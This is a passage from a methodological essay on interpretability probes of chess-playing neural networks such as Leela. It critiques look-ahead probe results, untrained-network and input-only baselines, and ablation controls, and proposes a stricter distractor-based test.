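where h_y and h_t₁ are the vectors of the two squares at one layer, U and V are learned matrices with 32 rows and 768 columns each, and c is a learned offset. This is the bilinear probe that Hewitt and Liang used for dependency edges, with the first-move square in place of the word and the third-move square in place of its parent. The product UᵀV has a rank of at most 32, the same as in one of Leela's attention heads, the components that move information between squares.

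The probe receives t₁ as part of its input, so it doesn't have to find the first move. A second bilinear probe then predicts the square the piece comes from. The abstract gives 92% as the accuracy for the whole move, but the results section gives it for the landing square alone. Accuracy on complete moves can't be higher than 92%, since a complete move is correct only if its landing square is.

The puzzles come from the chess website Lichess. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 and used a much weaker network, Little Demon 2, to pick out the difficult ones. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

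- Little Demon 2 gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela gave each of the player's moves at least 50%.
- Little Demon 2 gave the opponent's reply at least 50%.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. They trained the probe on 70% of them and tested it on the rest.

This filter makes the result more convincing because the third moves in these puzzles aren't obvious. Little Demon 2 rates the third move as unlikely even when given the position in which the player makes it. But a probe trained on nearly 16,000 such puzzles could still learn what their third moves have in common. The filter also limits the result to puzzles in which Leela finds every move and the reply is easy to guess.

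Filtering also changed the mix of puzzles. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, mainly because the player often sacrifices a piece. Jenner and colleagues report weaker results on the other 17%. The probe could score 92% overall with only 53% accuracy on those puzzles if it got all the others right, so the separate results they plot for the two groups are worth checking.

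### What the untrained copy can't rule out

Guessing among 64 squares gives an accuracy of 1.6%, so the probe of the untrained network does more than nine times better than chance. This isn't surprising, because an untrained network still receives the board as input. For each square, the input shows which piece stands there and encodes which other squares some type of piece could reach from that square in one move. Random layers scramble this information but don't necessarily destroy it.

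Third moves may land near the enemy king or on an enemy piece unusually often, and some squares are probably more common than others. In some puzzles, the third move lands on the same square as the first, and a bilinear probe can learn to favour that square by comparing the two vectors. A probe could reach 15% accuracy by using these patterns to narrow the board down to six or seven plausible squares and guessing among them.

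The trained network's much higher score shows that training made the third-move square far easier for a probe to read. The untrained network's 15% may still understate what a probe could get from the board, since fifteen random layers could make the board harder to read than it was in the raw input. Checking this requires a baseline probe trained on the raw input alone.

A more serious alternative is that the trained network, unlike the untrained copy, computes useful facts about the current position, such as which pieces attack which squares and how exposed the king is. The probe multiplies features of the first-move square by features of each candidate square, so it could combine "a sacrifice next to the king" with "a square from which a rook can give check" and often find the right answer, even if the network never combined them itself.

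Even if the network itself marks h4 as the next destination, it may not have calculated anything move by move. It may have recognised a pattern learned from many games, that a knight sacrifice on g6 often goes with a rook move to h4. Recognition and calculation would both leave the third-move square in the activations, so probe accuracy can't show which one occurred. The probe is better evidence against a simpler suggestion, that Leela has no information about what comes next and usually finds the first move because it looks natural. If that were true, the probe would have much less to read.

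### Ablation controls are not distractors

In a different experiment, Jenner and colleagues switch off part of the network (ablation) and measure how its choice of first move changes. There they also compare the right piece with other pieces and the right square with a random one.

They found attention heads whose patterns follow the legal moves of one type of piece: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square the rook moved to, except to its starting square. This lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Blocking the heads for other piece types, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect.

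Another ablation zeroed a single connection in one head of the twelfth layer, the one that passes information from the third-move square to the first-move square. In more than 10% of puzzles, this too lowered the log odds by more than 1.5. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections all at once had a much smaller effect.

These controls show that the damage comes from blocking particular information, not from disturbing the network in general. They don't make the probe's task harder, because an ablation involves no probe and no options to choose from. The look-ahead probe's distractors are the 63 other squares on the board, most of which the player's pieces can't reach on the third move.

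The two kinds of control also support different conclusions. The ablations suggest that Leela uses information stored on the third-move square, but that information might not be the identity of the third move. The probe shows that the identity is readable, but not that Leela uses it.

### Moves further ahead

Diogo Cruz's *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extended the probes to the seventh move, the player's fourth. It sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In the group 12345, for example, all five moves land on different squares. In 1123456, the reply lands on the same square as the first move, and every later move lands on a new square.

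Probe accuracy generally fell as the moves got further away. It was low on the seventh move, where Cruz describes it as only slightly better than on the untrained network. He concludes that Leela considers moves up to the seventh, based on this result and a small effect from patching the seventh-move square. The probe result alone is weak support for that conclusion. It also isn't strong evidence of a limit on how far ahead Leela looks, because the dataset of seven-move lines has only 2,200 puzzles, about a tenth as many as the main one, and a probe with less training data may miss information that the network contains.

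Probes could also predict the opponent's moves, although patching their squares had no clear direct effect on Leela's choice. In the group 12345, the fourth move, which is the opponent's, was harder to predict than the player's fifth. How far ahead a move is therefore only partly explains how well probes can predict it.

The untrained network's higher accuracy on the first two moves may reflect common patterns in chess openings, as Cruz suggests. It may also arise because the board is still identical or nearly identical to the input when the players make these moves. By the fifth move, four moves have changed the board, so the input is a poorer guide.

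Because the baseline falls with distance, a graph of the trained network's accuracy alone can be misleading. Suppose a probe of the trained network scores 90% on the second move and 70% on the fifth, while the untrained baseline scores 35% and 10%. The trained network's accuracy drops by 20 points between the two moves, but its lead over the baseline grows from 55 points to 60.

Moves that share a square give a probe another shortcut. A rule that always predicts the first move's landing square would be correct for the reply's landing square in 83% of the 22,500 puzzles, without using the board position. A probe that receives the first-move square could easily learn this rule, and its accuracy on the reply would then be very weak evidence of look-ahead. Sorting the puzzles by pattern, as Cruz did, at least helps identify these cases.

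Anyone repeating these experiments should check the puzzle filter first. Cruz gives the cut-offs for Little Demon 2 in the original dataset as 5% for the player's first move and 70% for the reply, but the original paper gives 10% and 50%.

### Probing the board and the first move

Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, used the input-only baselines that the Leela studies lack. They trained an image-editing network on a million chess puzzles. It receives a picture of the board and marks the best move by tinting the starting square blue and the landing square red. Its training targets don't include the opponent's reply or the player's next move, so they probed it for both.

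The probe is a logistic regression that receives one square's vector of 4,096 activations and predicts whether the move in question starts or ends on that square. The same weights apply to all squares. Razlighi and colleagues trained the probes on 20,000 puzzles that the network had never seen. They chose the layer and other settings on a separate validation set, then evaluated only the chosen probe on 3,679 test puzzles, so the scores don't benefit from picking the best of many test results.

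They also removed the shared-square shortcut. When probing for the reply, they left out both squares of the first move, and when probing for the player's next move, they left out the squares of the first two moves. Otherwise a probe could score well by finding the square the network is about to move to, since replies often capture there. The exclusion changes the task slightly, because if the reply is such a capture, its landing square is no longer a candidate and the probe only has to find the capturing piece.

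The score is average precision. For one position, the probe's predictions rank the candidate squares. Each correct square has a precision, which is the share of correct squares in the ranking down to and including that square. The score is the average of these precisions. If a move's two squares rank first and fourth, the score is (1/1 + 2/4)/2, or 75%.

The simplest baseline gives the same kind of probe a description of the board around each square, wide enough to cover every piece, and the side to move. Another adds the true first move. The remaining two use the activations of the image network before its chess training, and the activations of the trained network paired with the labels of a different position. These are the main results, in percent:

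| Target | Chance | Board | Board and first move | Before chess training | After chess training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's reply | 2.7 | 32.1 | 40.9 | 39.2 | 47.8 |
| Player's next move | 2.5 | 38.0 | 41.4 | 39.0 | 47.1 |

The trained network beats the best baseline by 7.0 points on the reply (95% interval 6.0 to 7.9) and by 5.7 points on the next move (4.7 to 6.7). These gains are statistically clear but small compared with the network's lead over chance. The board and the first move alone account for more than four fifths of that lead on both targets.

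The chance figures are probably too low, which makes the lead over chance look larger than it is. They seem to be the share of candidate squares that are correct, but a random ranking scores higher than this on average because it sometimes puts the correct square near the top. With one correct square among 62, that average is about 7.6%. This doesn't affect the gains, which Razlighi and colleagues measure against much stronger baselines.

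For the reply, including the first move in the baseline reduces the trained network's gain from 15.7 points, measured against the board alone, to 7.0. Part of the extra 8.7 points would have come from the network having some idea of its own move, from which a probe can often guess the reply. The baseline is demanding because it always receives the correct first move, while the network picks the right one in well under half of its test puzzles.

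A linear probe of the board is still a limited baseline, because it can't represent a condition such as "this rook attacks that square and nothing stands in between". The gain shows that chess training made something about future moves easier to read, but attack patterns in the current position might be enough to explain the gain. An MLP on the board and the first move would be a harder test.

The Leela scores can't be compared directly with these, because the networks, puzzles and measures all differ. But the study does show that the missing input-only baseline for Leela should contain both the board and the first move, since the Leela probe receives the first-move square. The baseline doesn't need earlier positions, because Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned Leela to work without them. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* mostly uses the original network, which also receives the seven preceding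 positions, so an input-only baseline for that network would have to include them.

Razlighi and colleagues also trained a video version, which generates the opponent's reply and later moves after its own. They forced the frames showing the reply to contain either the strongest answer to the network's move or a weak one. The first move changed in only 0.8% of 1,000 puzzles. A network can produce a continuation without using it to choose its move, so a future move that a probe can decode from the image version may not influence the first move either.

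### Networks that never see the board

Untrained networks are a more informative baseline when the input doesn't show the property directly. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Adam Karvonen trained language models on the text of 16 million games, one character at a time. The input never included the board, so the models had to track the pieces from the moves.

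Karvonen trained a separate linear probe for each square to say whether it was empty or which of the twelve kinds of piece stood on it. The best accuracies at any layer were, in percent:

| Network | Contents of a square | Player skill |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6 | 90.5 |
| 8 layers, trained | 99.1 | 88.6 |
| 16 layers, untrained | 74.7 | 69.3 |
| 8 layers, untrained | 75.0 | 70.2 |

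A probe can probably reach 75% accuracy on an untrained network with very little information about the game. Many squares are usually empty, and others often still hold the piece that started there. A probe with separate weights for each square can learn that square's usual contents. Reporting the accuracy of always guessing each square's most common contents would show how much the untrained activations add.

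Karvonen's F1 scores for each type of piece are clearer. F1 combines the share of real pieces that the probe identifies with the share of its identifications that are correct. For the untrained 16-layer network, F1 was 0.82 for empty squares but between 0.47 and 0.67 for pieces. For the trained network, it was above 0.98 for empty squares and every type of piece. The trained network's probes are therefore accurate on pieces as well as empty squares, although an accuracy of 99.6% per square would still mean at least one error on about a quarter of boards if errors were independent.

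This is stronger evidence about the network than a similar result for Leela would be. Leela receives the position of every piece, so reading the pieces from its activations would only show that it hadn't discarded its input. Finding the pieces from a list of moves requires applying the moves one after another, which a linear probe can't do.

The skill probe separates players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. On an untrained network, its accuracy rises in deeper layers even though no layer has learned anything. Karvonen calls this peculiar and does not explain it. Each random layer may mix in more of the earlier characters, so deeper layers would give the probe a broader summary of the game, including how often pieces capture or give check. Whatever the cause, a fair comparison is between each trained layer and the same layer of the untrained network.

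Karvonen also tested whether the models use the board information. He chose a piece the model was about to move, subtracted the probe's vector for that piece from the activations, and checked whether the model's next moves would be legal with the piece gone. For the 16-layer model, the share of legal moves rose from 40.5% to 92.0%. The intervention wasn't perfectly precise, since in his example it also made the other pawns less distinct in the model's representation.

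### A comparison direction for pins

A successful intervention needs a comparison, just as a probe does. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) looks for representations of absolute pins in a 270-million-parameter chess network that plays without search. In an absolute pin, a piece can't legally leave a line because its own king would then be in check.

The probe's accuracy at identifying pins is well above that of three baselines: one that uses only the positions of the pieces, one trained on the activations of an untrained network, and one trained on random labels. Shifting the activations along the direction that separates pinned from unpinned positions also changes the network's estimate of who is winning. These results would normally count as good evidence that the network represents pins and uses that information.

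The study then repeated the intervention with a different direction, for the broader fact that a king and a bishop, rook or queen stand on the same line. This direction was nearly at right angles to the pin direction, yet shifts of equal size along it had a larger effect. The effect of the pin direction is therefore not specific to pins. A random direction would have been a much easier comparison, just as a random pair of squares is an easier distractor than a legal move. Most directions in a large network probably have little to do with chess, so a larger effect than that of a random direction shows only that the chosen direction matters in some way.

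Two further results weaken the case that the pin direction guides play. The intervention rarely changed the network's recommended move, even when it changed the network's estimate of the position. The probe also did best at a different layer from the one where the intervention had the largest effect, both in this network and in a smaller version with 9 million parameters. The probe's accuracy still shows that pins are readable.

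### A proposed test of the Leela probe

A control task and a set of matched distractors could answer some of the questions about Leela. The studies above report no results for the design proposed below.

For the control task, a researcher assigns each of the 64 squares where a first move can land a random third-move square, sampled in proportion to how often third moves land on it. If the researcher assigns b3 to g6, every puzzle whose first move lands on g6 has the label b3, in both the training and test sets. The probe can memorise these labels because first-move squares, unlike whole positions, recur often.

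The probe can probably learn these labels very well. With 64 points spaced around a circle, one for each square, U can map each square's vector to its own point, and V can map each first-move square's vector to the point of its assigned partner. The dot product is then largest for the partner. This takes two dimensions, and the probe has 32. Control accuracy on Leela could therefore be close to 100%, and selectivity could be negative, without casting doubt on the original result. In the real puzzles, the same first-move square goes with many different third-move squares, so memorising pairs helps much less.

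The control is more informative on the untrained copy. If the probe learns the random pairs there too, it can recognise first-move squares in the untrained activations. It could therefore also have memorised real pairs of squares, yet it scored only 15% on the real task, so memorisation can't explain the 92%. If the probe fails to learn the random pairs, the first-move square is hard to recover from the untrained activations, and 15% may understate the accuracy that memorised pairs can give. A lookup table that returns the most common third-move square for each first-move square would then give a better estimate.

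To choose the distractors, the researcher takes the position after the opponent's reply, lists the squares the player's pieces can legally reach, and draws three that differ from the true one. Few of these will be correct by accident. Razlighi and colleagues checked Lichess puzzles with a strong engine and found an equally good alternative in only 0.7% of the later positions. The researcher should also run an answer-only baseline to check whether the true square can be identified from the four options alone, for instance because it tends to be nearest the enemy king.

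The existing probe will score at least as high on this test as on the full board, because whenever it ranks the true square above all 63 others, it also ranks it above any three of them. A probe that could only identify the squares the player could reach, and guessed among them, would score about 5% on the full board if there were 20 such squares, so the 92% already rules out that explanation. The test is more useful for low scores, such as the 15% on the untrained copy or the accuracy on the seventh move, where the distractors would come from the position just before that move.

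A stricter version draws the distractors from the other squares that the same piece could reach, so that knowing which piece will move is no help. The researcher should also train the bilinear probe on the board and the first move in place of the activations. Each of these results would exclude one explanation:

| Result | Explanation it would exclude |
|---|---|
| The probe of the untrained copy learns the random pairs almost perfectly | Memorised pairs of squares produce the 92% |
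| The lookup table scores far below 92% | The most common third square for each first square produces the 92% |
| A probe with a low score on the full board scores well above 25% against reachable squares | It detects only where the player's pieces can go |
| It also scores well above 25% against the same piece's other squares | It detects only which piece will move and where that piece can go |
| The probe of the board and the first move scores far below 92% | A bilinear probe can find the third-move square without Leela's layers |
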